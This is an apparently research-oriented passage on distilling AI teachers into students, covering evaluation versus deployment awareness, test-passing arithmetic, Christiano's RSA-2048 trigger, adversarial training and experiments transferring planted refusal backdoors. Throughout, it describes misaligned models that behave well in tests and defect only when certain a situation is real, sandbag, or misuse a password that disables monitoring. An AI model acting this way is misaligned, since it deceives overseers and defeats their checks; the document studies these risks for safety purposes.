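A model shows evaluation awareness when it recognizes evidence that is much more likely in a test than in real use, and deployment awareness when it recognizes evidence that is much more likely in real use than in any test. Better staging removes the first kind of evidence but not the second, which appears only in real situations. A teacher might therefore find every test and most of its real work ambiguous, yet still be certain that a few jobs are real.

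Even a few situations that cannot be convincingly staged may be enough to hide a teacher's misalignment. If a teacher meets 10,000 high-stakes situations in its working life and is certain that 1 per cent of them are real, it acts in 100 situations without suspecting a test. None of the developer's tests resembles those 100, so neither the tests nor the distillation prompts show how the teacher behaves in them. A misaligned teacher that misbehaved only when it was certain a situation was real would pass every test, including those it did not recognise as tests.

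Realistic tests still work well against a less careful misaligned teacher, one that misbehaves unless it notices a test, because it risks detection whenever it fails to notice one. A misaligned teacher that behaves well by default is much harder to catch this way.

A strategic model would care whether an action could succeed and whether anyone could respond to it, and these questions may matter more than whether the model is in a test or deployed. A deployed model whose every action goes to a reviewer has little more freedom than a model in a test. Measuring whether a model believes it is deployed might therefore miss the belief that governs its conduct.

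### A thousand clean tests

Kovařík and colleagues illustrate the difference with an AI coding assistant. A company runs it on 1,000 tests and then, if none reveals a problem, uses it 10,000 times. The assistant may be aligned, in which case it always tries to write secure code, or misaligned. Before testing, the company considers the two equally likely. The simplest version of the argument assumes that a misaligned assistant defects, by writing code with a security hole, in a random 1 per cent of cases, and that the company detects every defection. After 1,000 clean tests the odds of misalignment are

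$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.99^{1000}}{0.5 \times 1^{1000}} \approx 0.000043$$

or about 1 in 23,000, which Kovařík and colleagues round to less than 1 in 20,000. This looks like excellent evidence. If the unlikely happened and the assistant was misaligned, the company could expect about 100 insecure programs from its 10,000 uses.

The calculation uses a single defection rate for tests and deployment. If conduct depends on context there are two rates, $p_{\text{test}}$ and $p_{\text{deploy}}$, and the odds after 1,000 clean tests become

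$$(1-p_{\text{test}})^{1000}$$

The deployment rate does not appear. The distillation objective has the same gap, since a situation outside $D$ contributes nothing to the loss.

| Defection rate in tests | Chance of 1,000 clean tests if misaligned | Probability of misalignment afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.004% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 37% | 27% |
| 0.01% | 90% | 48% |
| 0 | 100% | 50% |

In the bottom row, the company has learned nothing from its 1,000 tests, because they would have looked the same even if the assistant defected in all of its 10,000 uses.

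Even a modest doubt about the 1 per cent assumption removes most of the reassurance. Suppose that nine in ten misaligned assistants would defect at random as described, and one in ten would never defect in a test. After the clean tests, the odds that the assistant is misaligned are about 1 in 10 instead of 1 in 23,000. Even a million tests would leave the odds at about 1 in 10, because almost all the remaining risk comes from the assistants that never defect in a test.

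Redwood Research's *Behavioral red-teaming is unlikely to produce clear, strong evidence* gives a more pessimistic estimate of how much evidence a clean record provides. It considers whether a thorough search for inputs that make a model misbehave can show that the model isn't scheming, which means deliberately trying to subvert its developers' safety measures. A developer might want the results to be about 20 times as likely from a model that isn't scheming as from one that is. Redwood Research thinks that a factor of 2 is attainable and that even 10 would be very hard. Starting from even odds, a factor of 2 leaves a 33 per cent probability of scheming, and a factor of 20 leaves about 5 per cent. Redwood Research's estimates are judgements rather than measurements, but unlike the simple calculation, they allow for the possibility that 1,000 tests all fail for the same reason.

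A student trained on the clean answers would see the same secure code whether its teacher was aligned or merely never defected in tests.

### Trusting a friend who was never tempted

A lack of direct tests is not always a good reason for doubt. People often trust someone in a situation that person has never faced. Carlsmith says he can be quite confident that his best friend Bob would not kill him given the chance, although Bob has never had the chance. Engineers also landed astronauts on the Moon at the first attempt.

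Both examples depend on favourable conditions. The Moon behaves the same way during a rehearsal as at any other time. Bob's friends have watched him for years when he had no reason to perform. They also know a lot about how humans generally behave, but observers of a new kind of mind have no equivalent knowledge.

Carlsmith is nonetheless hopeful about replacing it. Researchers can test an AI in a vast number of safe situations, change one detail at a time, and repeat the experiment at different stages of training, all quickly and cheaply. Nobody could study Bob this way. Carlsmith thinks it plausible that AI systems will soon undergo far more behavioural testing than even highly trusted humans do. He also warns that the human standard may not be the right one, because the evidence has to be good enough for the power the AI would be given.

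This is the best reply to the argument about mistakes, provided that the teacher is not trying to mislead anyone. If a developer finds that a teacher asks permission before deleting a file, before spending a large budget and before changing another team's code, the developer has some reason to expect it to ask before it touches a successor's training data. More experiments of the same kind add little if the teacher is choosing its behaviour to look trustworthy, so Carlsmith's plan requires developers to rule out that kind of deception first.

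### Tests inside a laboratory's real work

The argument that these prompts cost too much to stage is weakest when applied to the laboratory itself. An outside researcher testing whether a model would sabotage its successor has to invent the successor. The developer can use its actual code, data and plans, as *Entanglement* acknowledges, and may need to fake only one permission or one message. Developers distill their own models, so high cost is a much better explanation of why outsiders cannot make these prompts than of why the laboratory cannot.

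Frequent tests of this kind could also catch a teacher that misbehaves very rarely. Suppose that staged opportunities outnumber real ones by $N$ to 1, come in random order and look the same to the teacher. Then the probability that its first misdeed falls in a staged opportunity is

$$\frac{N}{N+1}$$

With one staged opportunity for each real one, the chance of catching the teacher's first misdeed in a staged opportunity is 50 per cent, and with nine it is 90 per cent. These figures hold however often the teacher misbehaves, provided the developer recognises the misdeed. The remaining 10 per cent chance is high if the misdeed is an escape.

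The laboratory still has to prevent the teacher's action from having its normal effect. If the teacher recommends a change to the successor's training, someone must keep it out of the real run, and if the test continues, someone must invent the results. Stopping after the first decision avoids the need to invent results, but the laboratory then doesn't learn what the teacher would have done next. Genuine material also cannot make an implausible event plausible. In the shutdown scenario that Kissane and colleagues tested, real files added little realism because the shutdown itself suggested a test.

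Even so, real work can supply prompts that outsiders could never write. A waiting period like Anthropic's 14 days would give a laboratory time to stage tests before a new model began capabilities research. Logs from each period of supervised work could provide prompts for the next student. These prompts would only show how the teacher behaved with the authority it had actually received, so the laboratory would still have to extrapolate each time it granted more.

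### Hiding which task is real

A developer can also try to keep the teacher uncertain by restoring it to the same starting state before every task, so that it cannot use memories of earlier tasks to work out where it is in the sequence. *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) analyses this idea with game theory. In the paper's model, an agent takes several tests and then, if the developer approves, does a real task. In every test and in the real task, the agent chooses between an action that the developer wants and one that a misaligned agent prefers.

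The tests work only if the agent doesn't know which task is real. Chen and colleagues call their two effects screening and discipline. In screening, a misaligned agent sometimes takes the bad action in a test, because the task might be its only real chance, and so reveals itself. In discipline, the agent sometimes takes the good action because it needs to pass, and this restraint carries over into the real task.

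According to Kovařík and colleagues, if the coding assistant cannot tell tests from deployment and gains nothing from deployment unless it defects, its best policy is to defect on about one task in 1,000. The 1,000 tests then have about a 63 per cent chance of catching it. If it passes, it produces about 10 insecure programs in 10,000 uses.

Discipline is of little help when a single bad action would be a catastrophe. In Chen and colleagues' model, the good action is worth $G$ to the developer and the bad action costs 1, so using an agent that takes the good action with probability $g$ pays off only if

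$$gG - (1-g) \ge 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad g \ge \frac{1}{1+G}$$

If the bad action does a thousand times as much harm as the good action does good, $g$ must be at least 99.9 per cent. A misaligned agent would accept that much restraint only if it valued the bad action about a thousand times as much as it disliked the good one. A developer deciding whether to give a model real authority therefore mostly needs screening.

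Chen and colleagues prove that enough tests can make screening as reliable as the developer likes, even when the agent sees evidence that partly reveals which task it is doing. The result changes when the evidence is conclusive, as in Kovařík and colleagues' model, where some observations are possible only in deployment. If deployment is likely to contain such an observation, a misaligned agent may behave well in every test and defect later, however many tests are run. If instead the tests are likely to contain conclusive evidence that they are tests, the agent may defect whenever it sees none, in which case testing can catch it.

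Restricting what the agent can read makes conclusive evidence rarer, but the restriction has to apply in deployment as well as in tests. This is feasible for a narrow job such as checking one piece of code. A model that spends weeks helping to design its successor needs notes from earlier weeks and a broad view of the project, which limits how much the developer can withhold. The developer then chooses between a model it can test well and one that can do the whole job.

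### Asking the teacher to cooperate

A more open approach is to explain to the model that realistic tests are necessary and expensive. The developer can ask it to use only the information its task requires, not to investigate whether the task is real, and to report if it becomes certain either way.

Distillation would benefit from honest reports of how certain the teacher was that a scenario was real. In the blackmail example, a developer could not tell from the overall rate of misconduct how often the teacher had taken the scenario for real. With these reports, the developer could separate those runs from the others. The request for a report would also have to appear in real work, or its presence would distinguish tests from deployment.

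Cooperation does not create the missing situation. Some jobs involve so much real detail that even a well-meaning model would become certain without looking for clues, and it would report certainty so often that developers could not use the reports to identify a misaligned model. A misaligned model may also not report at all. Developers would have to act on inconvenient reports even when they wanted to release the model. The method is therefore best suited to improving the prompts of a teacher that the developer already has reason to trust.

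### Humans in the model's place

A developer cannot safely let an untrusted model explore a real laboratory to see whether it can tell the laboratory from a test, but the developer could send trusted people instead. Under one proposal, a team of human experts works in two sets of environments. One set imitates the tests, and the other has real tools, a real computing cluster and real internet access. If the experts, with AI assistance, cannot tell the two sets apart, a model with about the same abilities probably cannot either.

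Models can infer a surprising amount from text, so the proposal adds a classifier. Researchers label transcripts of the team's sessions as test or real, then train a model to predict the labels. This uses the model's skill at interpreting evidence without letting it act. It doesn't account for a model that might use that skill to decide where to look, and so gather evidence that no human collected.

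The exercise would estimate an upper limit on what a human-level model could notice. The limit is cautious in some respects, because people may recognise things that a model could not. But a superhuman model might exceed it, and the exercise has to resemble the model's real work closely enough to be relevant.

Human sessions are also expensive, so there will be few of them. Suppose a team completes 300 sessions in the real environment and never becomes sure that one is real. By the $3/n$ rule for clean samples, up to 1 per cent of such sessions could still be recognisable as real, the same rate that left 100 situations out of 10,000 in the earlier example. The exercise can expose poor staging and support a claim that a model would seldom be certain, but not a claim that it would never be certain.

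### Strategic teachers and other teachers

The most pessimistic conclusions require a teacher that has goals its developer would reject, understands that tests come before deployment, and adjusts its behavior accordingly. A low rate of deployment awareness becomes a reliable way to pass tests only for such a teacher. Nobody has shown that a current model is like this. Souly and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage in their simulated laboratory, although a careful saboteur would have produced the same result.

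A model can also behave differently under test without planning to. Kovařík and colleagues describe an experiment by other researchers with digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves. The researchers wanted to avoid organisms that multiplied quickly, so they measured the copying rate in particular episodes. The organisms evolved to copy themselves slowly in those episodes and quickly in all others. They did not understand the test, but selection had favoured those that did well when measured, and training could shape a model in the same way. The 1,000-test calculation fails for that model too. However, its good behaviour might depend on some accidental feature of the tests, and a developer that varied them widely would have a fair chance of finding this out.

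Other limits apply to every teacher, including an honest one. A prompt that is safe to run leaves out the real danger, nobody can repeat a disaster to collect better data, and an outsider still has to pay for the invented details. These limits may matter little for an honest teacher, though. If it behaves the same way whether or not it believes a situation is real, its staged answer is the right one for the student to copy, and the developer's difficulty is proving that the teacher behaves this way.

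An honest teacher can still mislead its student when a scenario doesn't make sense. If a trade expert is asked for advice on an invented crisis in which the export figures contradict each other, the advice will depend on which figures the expert decides to ignore, even if the expert is honest and doesn't care whether the crisis is a test. A teacher that knows a lot about AI research could have the same difficulty with an invented laboratory, and the student would then learn how the teacher resolves contradictions in a scenario.

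## A factored RSA-2048 number and other situations beyond the teacher's abilities

A developer could give a model real authority inside a laboratory, but only by taking a serious risk. Other situations would be safe to put in a prompt, but nobody knows how to produce them. The best-known example is a prompt containing the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number.

RSA encryption relies on the fact that multiplying two large prime numbers is easy but recovering them from their product is extremely hard. The company RSA Security published a list of such products and challenged people to factor them. One is RSA-2048, named after its length in bits.

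Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, imagined a model that behaves badly only when its input contains the factors of this number. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* discusses the example as a problem for adversarial training, in which a second system, the adversary, searches for inputs that make a model misbehave so that training can penalise the misbehaviour. If $N$ is RSA-2048, the model's rule is

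$$\text{misbehave on } x \iff x \text{ contains } p, q > 1 \text{ with } pq = N$$

The adversary can know this rule exactly and still be unable to write an $x$ that satisfies it. A developer writing distillation prompts has the same problem. But if somebody eventually publishes the factors of RSA-2048, the model may well receive them as input during use.

### Whether anyone can produce the factors

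The website *Is RSA broken?* still listed RSA-2048 as unbroken on 1 December 2026. The largest RSA number factored by then had 896 bits. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that an Anthropic researcher factored it in September using Claude and idle graphics processors. Sixteen days earlier, the engineer Eric Lu had posted a 130-digit factor of the 862-bit RSA-260. Anyone could confirm Lu's result with a single division, as Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* explains.

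RSA-2048 is far harder to factor than RSA-260. Cook estimates in *New RSA number factored* that breaking a 2,048-bit key would take 2³⁴ (more than ten billion) times as much effort, assuming current methods and no powerful quantum computer.

Gidney (2025), in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers*, estimates that a quantum computer with fewer than a million noisy qubits (error-prone quantum bits) could factor an RSA-2048 number in under a week. A 2019 estimate he co-wrote required 20 million qubits. Farkas (2026), in *A Quantum Computer Could Crack Major Internet Encryption in Just 3 Days*, reports on a more recent study. No such machine exists yet, and *Is RSA broken?* gives 21 as the largest number that quantum hardware has factored with the relevant algorithm. The factors may one day be public, but a developer can't put them in a prompt today.

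### Why another number will not do

A developer could instead multiply two large primes and show the teacher the product with its factors, but the teacher can check that the product isn't the published number. Suppose the published number were only 8,633, which is 89 × 97, and nobody knew its factors. If the developer's prompt contained 10,403 and its factors, 101 and 103, a teacher that changes its behavior only when shown the factors of 8,633 would multiply 101 by 103, get a different number, and behave as usual.

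The developer could also lie about which number was published. This might fool a teacher that didn't remember the digits and couldn't look them up, or one that remembered only some of them. Given a 1,024-bit prime $p'$, the developer can find another prime $q'$ very close to $N/p'$, where $N$ is RSA-2048, and the product $p'q'$ will agree with $N$ in roughly its first 300 digits. But this fails if the teacher compares all 617 digits, because a product that matched every digit would be a factorisation of RSA-2048.

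The developer might notice a full check, because a language model is unlikely to multiply two 300-digit numbers in a single step of its computation. It would probably have to run a program or write out a long calculation, and the developer could watch for either. A quick partial check would be easier to hide, but false factors would be more likely to pass it. The developer could also replace the RSA-2048 number throughout the training data before the model learned it, but the model could then rely on some other published puzzle.

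The developer can still use their own number to see how the teacher reacts to a large factorisation in general, but not to test a rule about RSA-2048 specifically.

*Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* extends the example to any condition that is easier for a model to check than for anyone to create. The date is one such condition. Anyone can type a false date into a prompt, but if the model also checks for later news, the developer has to invent that news. Other conditions may be impossible to meet. The SHA-512 function turns any text into a string of 512 bits, and computer scientists expect, but have not proved, that some text produces all zeros. A developer who found a rule about that text would not know whether the rule could ever matter.

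Nobody has reported a deployed model with a rule like Christiano's, and ordinary training gives a model no obvious reason to acquire one. The essay concerns a deceptive model, which would try to appear well behaved during training while looking for a reliable sign that training is over. If the teacher were honest, the missing prompt would matter little.

### Cures, cleverer models and tasks that last months

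Carlsmith lists several situations in which a developer might want to know how an AI would behave but has no way to find out yet: a factored RSA-2048 number, a genuine cure for cancer, the invention of nanotechnology and a large improvement in the model's own intelligence. Carlsmith treats this as separate from the problem of danger, since the data would be unavailable even if it were safe to collect.

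Some of these situations are easier to imitate than others. A teacher can spot a false factorisation at once by multiplying the factors, but confirming a cancer cure would take clinical trials, so the teacher may have to accept a prompt's claim that one exists. A developer could then learn how the teacher would write about the cure or advise on who should get it first, but not what it would do with the details of a treatment that worked, because nobody can supply them.

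No prompt can make the teacher much more intelligent. The developer can tell it that it has become cleverer, but the answer will still come from the same network. This matters because a defect or a failure of reasoning may be the only reason a model appears aligned. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* calls this suboptimality alignment. Such a model might not be deceptive now but would become so if it had more time to think or more information about its situation. Its answers could be sincere and still be a poor guide to how a more capable version would behave.

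A developer can look for early signs of this by giving the teacher more time to think, or by comparing weaker and stronger models from the same family. If conduct stays good as ability grows, that is some reason to expect the successor to behave well too. But the developer can test only the models it has, and the successor is supposed to be stronger than any of them.

Carlsmith also mentions months-long tasks, for which it is hard to collect enough usable examples. With enough money, a developer could get 1,000 examples of a six-month task in six months by running 1,000 copies at once. But staged scenarios usually need revision, and five rounds would take two and a half years. The teacher would probably be obsolete by then. A shortened version would be quicker but would leave out the notes and commitments that build up over months of work.

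### Inability that looks like restraint

A situation can also exist without the teacher ever getting to it. Suppose that an agent must complete 30 steps before it obtains a password that could switch off its monitoring. The teacher succeeds at each step with probability 0.9, the student succeeds with probability 0.99, and any failure ends the attempt. Their chances of reaching the password are

$$0.9^{30} \approx 0.042 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.99^{30} \approx 0.740$$

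Now suppose that both models would misuse the password in half of the cases where they obtained it.

| Out of 1,000 attempts | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches the password after 30 steps | 42 | 740 |
| Misuses it | 21 | 370 |
| Would reach it if the task had 60 steps | 2 | 547 |

The two models are equally likely to misuse the password once they reach the point of choosing whether to, but the student misuses it more than 17 times as often overall. The student is $1.1^n$ times as likely to reach that choice after $n$ steps, so the gap grows quickly with the length of the task. Real agents can often recover from a mistake, which would raise both figures.

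A record with no misuse can mislead for the same reason. Suppose that another teacher with the same abilities makes 1,000 attempts and never misuses the password. The $3/n$ rule puts its rate of misuse below 0.3 per cent of attempts. But it obtains the password in only about 42 of those attempts, and the other 958 don't show what it would do with it. At 95 per cent confidence, its rate of misuse once it has the password could be as high as $1 - 0.05^{1/42}$, or about 7 per cent. A student with that disposition could misuse the password in about 5 per cent of all its attempts.

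The 958 failed attempts contain no decision about the password for a student to copy. They may still show useful habits, such as asking for help when stuck instead of forcing a way through. But a student that is better at the early steps will reach that decision without an example from these transcripts.

A teacher can also reach the critical point without understanding it. It might open a file containing the password, fail to see what the password is for, and go on with its work, whereas an honest teacher that understood would stop and tell someone. The transcript of the teacher that carried on looks like ordinary diligence, and a student that copies it learns to carry on too. A student capable enough to understand what the password does would not have learned from that transcript to leave it alone.

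Some definitions of good behaviour count inability as a pass. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* says a model behaves "acceptably" even if it makes an honest mistake or fails to do anything interesting. This standard is reasonable for judging whether a model has done harm, but it is less helpful for choosing a teacher, because a model too weak to cause trouble would always meet it.

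One way to tell inability from restraint is to instruct the teacher to misuse the password in a sealed copy of the environment. Its record of never misusing the password without being told to is much better evidence of restraint if it succeeds in this test than if it fails. A refusal leaves the question open. A failure might too, because an AI may deliberately underperform as part of a plan to gain power, as Carlsmith warns.

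### Letting the student reach the choice

On-policy distillation avoids the teacher's difficulty with the first 30 steps, because the student does the work and the teacher only scores the text. In 1,000 attempts, the student would reach the password about 740 times, compared with 42 for the teacher. The environment would still have to be safe.

The teacher may nevertheless fail to understand what it is scoring. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty*, describe the most common version of the method, which compares the two models' probabilities for each token the student wrote:

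$$\Delta = \log p_T(\text{token}) - \log p_S(\text{token})$$

A positive $\Delta$ makes the student more likely to write that token again, and a negative one makes it less likely.

Suppose the student has worked out what the password does and begins a report about it with probability 0.6. The teacher has not, and would begin a report with probability only 0.05. If the student begins the report, $\Delta$ is ln(0.05/0.6), or about −2.5, and training discourages reporting. If the student carries on with the task instead, $\Delta$ is ln(0.95/0.4), or about +0.9, and training encourages carrying on. Distillation therefore trains away the student's judgement, which was better than the teacher's.

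The teacher might do better if the student explained its reasoning. The teacher reads everything the student has written so far, so if the student has noted that the password would switch off monitoring, the teacher may recognise that the student should make a report instead of using the password, even if the teacher couldn't have obtained the password itself. This works only if the student writes down its reasoning truthfully and in terms the teacher can follow.

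### Teachers that fail every training problem

Yang and colleagues tested whether it matters that a teacher can solve the training problems. They paired each of two small students with two alternative teachers. One was a larger model trained in the same way as the student, and the other had received additional reinforcement learning on mathematics.

For each pair of teachers, the researchers selected 7,000 mathematics problems that both teachers had solved and 7,000 that both had failed. They distilled each student from each teacher on each set, then tested it on six sets of competition-style problems. The table shows the change in average accuracy, in percentage points.

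| Student | Teacher | Trained on failed problems | Trained on solved problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, 1.5B | JustRL, 1.5B, extra reinforcement learning | +6.1 | +4.4 |
| DeepSeek, 1.5B | DeepSeek, 7B, same recipe | 0.0 | −0.6 |
| Qwen3, 1.7B | Qwen3, 4B, extra reinforcement learning | +13.7 | +13.4 |
| Qwen3, 1.7B | Qwen3, 8B, same recipe | +1.2 | +0.2 |

The teachers with extra reinforcement learning helped their students even on problems the teachers had failed. The larger teachers barely helped their students, even on problems those teachers had solved. A problem counted as failed if the teacher's one sampled attempt gave the wrong answer, so the teacher could probably have solved some of the failed problems on another try.

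Yang and colleagues argue that the students learned a general way of reasoning. At some points in a solution, a model puts most of its probability on one continuation, and at others it spreads its probability over several, which keeps different lines of reasoning open. In the successful runs, the student came to concentrate or spread its probability at the same points as its teacher. To test whether this caused the improvement, the researchers imposed a successful teacher's pattern of certainty and uncertainty on another teacher, without changing the second teacher's preferences among tokens. The pattern alone was enough to improve the student.

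Some aspects of conduct might transfer in the same way. If a teacher regularly pauses to consider alternatives before doing something irreversible, a student could learn that habit even from tasks the teacher never finishes. This would be valuable because the student might then use its greater understanding where its teacher would have failed.

But a better search method helps in mathematics because the problem determines the correct answer, whatever the teacher prefers. A student that keeps its options open for longer has more chances to find that answer. In the password example, the student may already see both options clearly, and the outcome depends on which one it chooses. If a student with bad aims considered the options more carefully, it could misuse the password more skilfully. The experiment also tested only small models on mathematics, so it provides no direct evidence about conduct.

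### Describing a situation instead of producing it

Relaxed adversarial training, which Christiano proposed, does not require anyone to produce the input. The adversary supplies only a description of a situation, called a pseudo-input, such as "the input contains the factors of RSA-2048". An overseer judges whether the model would misbehave in any situation that fits the description, and training penalises the model if it would.

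Christiano required that it be reasonably easy for a model to behave well on every pseudo-input, and easy for the adversary to find one on which a bad model misbehaves. The first requirement rules out descriptions such as "inputs that would make the model want to kill everyone", because no model could be expected to behave well on them.

*Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* replaces that restriction with an estimate of how likely each situation is. If $\alpha$ is a description, the model's risk of misconduct in deployment is approximately

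$$\max_{\alpha}\; P(\alpha)\times P(\text{misconduct} \mid \alpha)$$

For example, if a model has a 20 per cent chance of seeing the factors in deployment and a 90 per cent chance of misbehaving if it does, the risk is 18 per cent, even if it never misbehaves in ordinary tests.

The 20 per cent is a forecast about the world. The 90 per cent is harder to estimate because nobody can run the model on the input and count the results. The overseer would need to know whether the model's good behaviour depends on some condition, what the model believes about the world, and what it would do in situations that nobody can create. If the model is searching for ways to achieve a goal, the overseer would also need to know the goal. The essay gives some grounds for hope, since a condition that the model can't recognise shouldn't affect its behaviour, but it concludes that the proposal has little chance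 without a way to see inside the model well enough to verify that it is safe. A capable model that can be verified this way must also exist, which the essay considers the most critical requirement.

A reliable overseer could tell the developer that the teacher would report a published factorisation, but this would not produce a distillation example, because the student needs an input and a response to train on.

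### Imposing an internal state

Latent adversarial training works on the model's activations instead of its input. If a model has an internal signal that becomes strong when it sees the factors of RSA-2048, a developer might be able to switch on that signal without having the factors. In practice, the adversary searches for a small change to the activations that makes the model misbehave, and training then teaches the model to behave well despite the change. With $h(x)$ for the activations at some layer, $\delta$ for the change, $g$ for the rest of the network and $\ell$ for a loss that is high when the model misbehaves, the aim is to find weights that minimise

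$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\; \ell\big(g(h(x)+\delta)\big)\right]$$

The limit $\varepsilon$ sets how large a change the adversary may make. Researchers have used this kind of training to weaken harmful rules they had planted in language models, without using any knowledge of what activated those rules. That is promising for Christiano's example, where the developer may not know the rule or any input that satisfies it.

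However, a planted rule may be easier to reach than one that a deceptive model has developed for itself. If $\varepsilon$ is too small, the adversary may never reproduce the state that the real factors would cause. If it is too large, the adversary may create states that no input could cause, and training may then damage useful abilities in an aligned model. For instance, a large enough change might make an aligned model misbehave by using its ability to predict what a dishonest opponent would do. A deceptive model could also spread its rule across the network in a form that no small change would activate.

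The method needs no detailed knowledge of the model's internals if the aim is only to make a model behave well across many altered states. But to record what the teacher would do in one particular situation, the developer would have to know that the imposed state matches that situation. The experiments on the blackmail scenario showed that suppressing ideas such as "fake" can easily affect other things too.

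Suppose the developer does find the right state, imposes it while the teacher reads a routine email, and records the teacher's warning to someone about a broken encryption standard. If the student trains on that warning with only the email as input, it will learn to give such warnings about routine emails. To learn the right lesson, the student would need the corresponding state imposed on it too. When the student has a different design, its activations do not line up with the teacher's, so the developer would have to find that state separately in the student.

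A developer could skip the teacher and use latent adversarial training directly on the student. That may be more practical, but the student would then learn from the developer's definition of misconduct rather than the teacher's example.

None of this can supply an ability that the teacher lacks. If a teacher could recognise the factors of RSA-2048, it may have an internal state for having seen them, which a developer could switch on. But a teacher that cannot understand what a password is for may have no state representing that understanding for the developer to switch on.

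## A refusal habit whose trigger is missing from the prompts

If a developer can't write a usable prompt for some critical situation and distils the teacher on ordinary prompts alone, the developer can't check what the student has inherited without bringing the situation about. Researchers can study an artificial version of this problem. They train a teacher to have a backdoor, which is a habit of behaving unusually whenever the input contains a trigger, such as a nonsense word. They then distil the teacher on prompts without the trigger. Unlike the factors of RSA-2048, the trigger is easy to type, so the researchers can test the student on exactly the situation that its training left out.

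### A planted refusal and four ways to pass it on

Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) ran this experiment on small Qwen and Gemma models in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*. They trained each teacher on about 1,000 harmless instructions, half with a trigger inserted. The teacher learned to answer the instructions with the trigger with a fixed sentence saying it lacked the capability to follow the instruction, and to answer the others as usual.

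Each teacher had two students, a fresh copy of the teacher's original model, without the backdoor training, and a smaller model from the same family. The distillation prompts were either 3,000 questions from Dolly, a public collection of everyday instructions, or 3,000 requests to continue a list of numbers. The students learned either from the teacher's text or from its probabilities for the 1,000 most likely tokens at each step.

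The table shows how often the students refused when the researchers inserted the trigger that transferred best, the words "name", "difference" and "many". With the same trigger, the Qwen teacher refused 99 per cent of the time and the Gemma teacher 100 per cent.

| Student | Before distillation | Text, numbers | Text, Dolly | Logits, numbers | Logits, Dolly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 1.7B | 0% | 0.5% | 3% | 9% | 69% |
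| Qwen3, 0.6B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 6.5% | 19% |
| Gemma, 4B | 1.5% | 2% | 1.5% | 2% | 85.5% |
| Gemma, 2B | 1.5% | 2% | 0% | 2.5% | 56.5% |

Training on the teacher's text barely changed the students, but logit distillation on the same Dolly prompts transferred much of the refusal habit. Most of the figures come from a single training run, so the small differences mean little, but chance is unlikely to explain a gap between 1.5 and 85.5 per cent.

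None of the students that inherited the habit reproduced the teacher's sentence exactly, so Mansurov and colleagues used a language model to judge which answers were refusals. Its judgments agreed with human labels on 98 per cent of a sample of 50. When the trigger was the number 19152, one student declined to list the best countries to visit "in 19152" and suggested that the year was a typo. A developer searching for the teacher's sentence would have found no sign that the habit had passed to the students.

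### Benchmark knowledge through the same channels

The researchers also trained teachers on two sets of multiple-choice science questions, GPQA and ARC-Challenge, and distilled those teachers into students through the same four channels. The distillation data contained no benchmark questions, but the students' average scores rose in every channel, including the one that used only lists of numbers. The gains were 1.9 to 4.8 percentage points on GPQA and 1.9 to 3.2 on ARC-Challenge.

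The GPQA result is weaker than it looks. The test has 198 questions with four options each, and the students began at 24 to 29 per cent, close to what guessing would give. A gain of three points is six more correct answers. The smaller Qwen student also gained two points from number lists generated by a teacher that had never trained on the benchmark.

ARC-Challenge provides better evidence, at least for Qwen. The smaller Qwen student scored 56.3 per cent after training on number lists from the benchmark-trained teacher, compared with 47.4 per cent after training on lists from the ordinary teacher. The Gemma students hardly changed. Mansurov and colleagues suggest that the larger one had little room to improve because it already scored 89 per cent, but the smaller one started at 78 per cent and did no better.

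They attribute the contrast to how broadly each kind of training changes the teacher. Benchmark training makes many of its answers slightly different from the original model's. Backdoor training changes the teacher more narrowly, because half of the examples teach it to keep its ordinary answers. Some of the benchmark gain may also come from practice in answering with a single letter, as the teachers were trained to do, rather than from knowledge of science.

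### Traces in the probabilities

Without its trigger, a backdoored teacher writes almost the same text as the original model, so a student that copies the text has almost nothing to learn the habit from. The probabilities can still differ. As an invented example, suppose the teacher's odds of refusing a prompt that contains $k$ of the three trigger words are

$$\frac{1}{10{,}000} \times 30^k$$

With one of the words, the teacher refuses about 0.3 per cent of the time. If 100 distillation prompts contain one word each, there is a 74 per cent chance that the teacher's text contains no refusals. But a student trained on the teacher's probabilities gets evidence from all 100 prompts that the word makes refusal about 30 times as likely. If it learns to multiply the odds of refusal by 30 for each word, its odds of refusing when all three appear are 27,000 to 10,000, a probability of 73 per cent,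 even though it has never seen them together. Real networks may not multiply the effects in this way, and a probability of 0.3 per cent contributes very little to the loss.

Two students can match the teacher on every distillation prompt and still differ elsewhere, but exact probabilities can greatly narrow down the weights that a matching student could have. Take a model that multiplies an input $x$ by $d$ weights and adds up the results:

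$$f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_dx_d$$

The teacher's exact scores on $d$ independent inputs give $d$ equations, which determine every weight and therefore the teacher's score on any other input. If the student learns only whether each score was positive or negative, many sets of weights remain possible.

Behrens and Zdeborová (2025), in *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, found a similar effect in small neural networks. They had a teacher memorise random labels, so a student could not infer the missing ones from a pattern. With three possible labels, students trained on the plain labels of 60 per cent of the examples got about 30 per cent of the rest right, roughly the same as guessing. Students trained on the teacher's probabilities for those examples got about 50 per cent right, and in some other settings, with enough examples, students recovered every missing label. The experiment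 shows that a teacher's probabilities on some inputs can carry information about its answers to others. A language model, however, has billions of weights, too many for any realistic set of prompts to determine them all.

There is also direct evidence that a teacher's probabilities carry backdoors. In *On-Policy Distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel*, Fu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) put a trigger in a small share of the prompts and removed every harmful response from the text the students wrote during training. The students still learned to respond harmfully to the trigger. In another test, the researchers replaced the teacher's probabilities with an average of those it gave with and without the trigger, and the students mostly did not learn the habit.

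### Common triggers and rare ones

Mansurov and colleagues chose the words "name", "difference" and "many" because they are common in the distillation data. The trigger was missing from the prompts only in the sense that the combination was unusual, so the 85.5 per cent figure doesn't show what happens when a situation is entirely absent.

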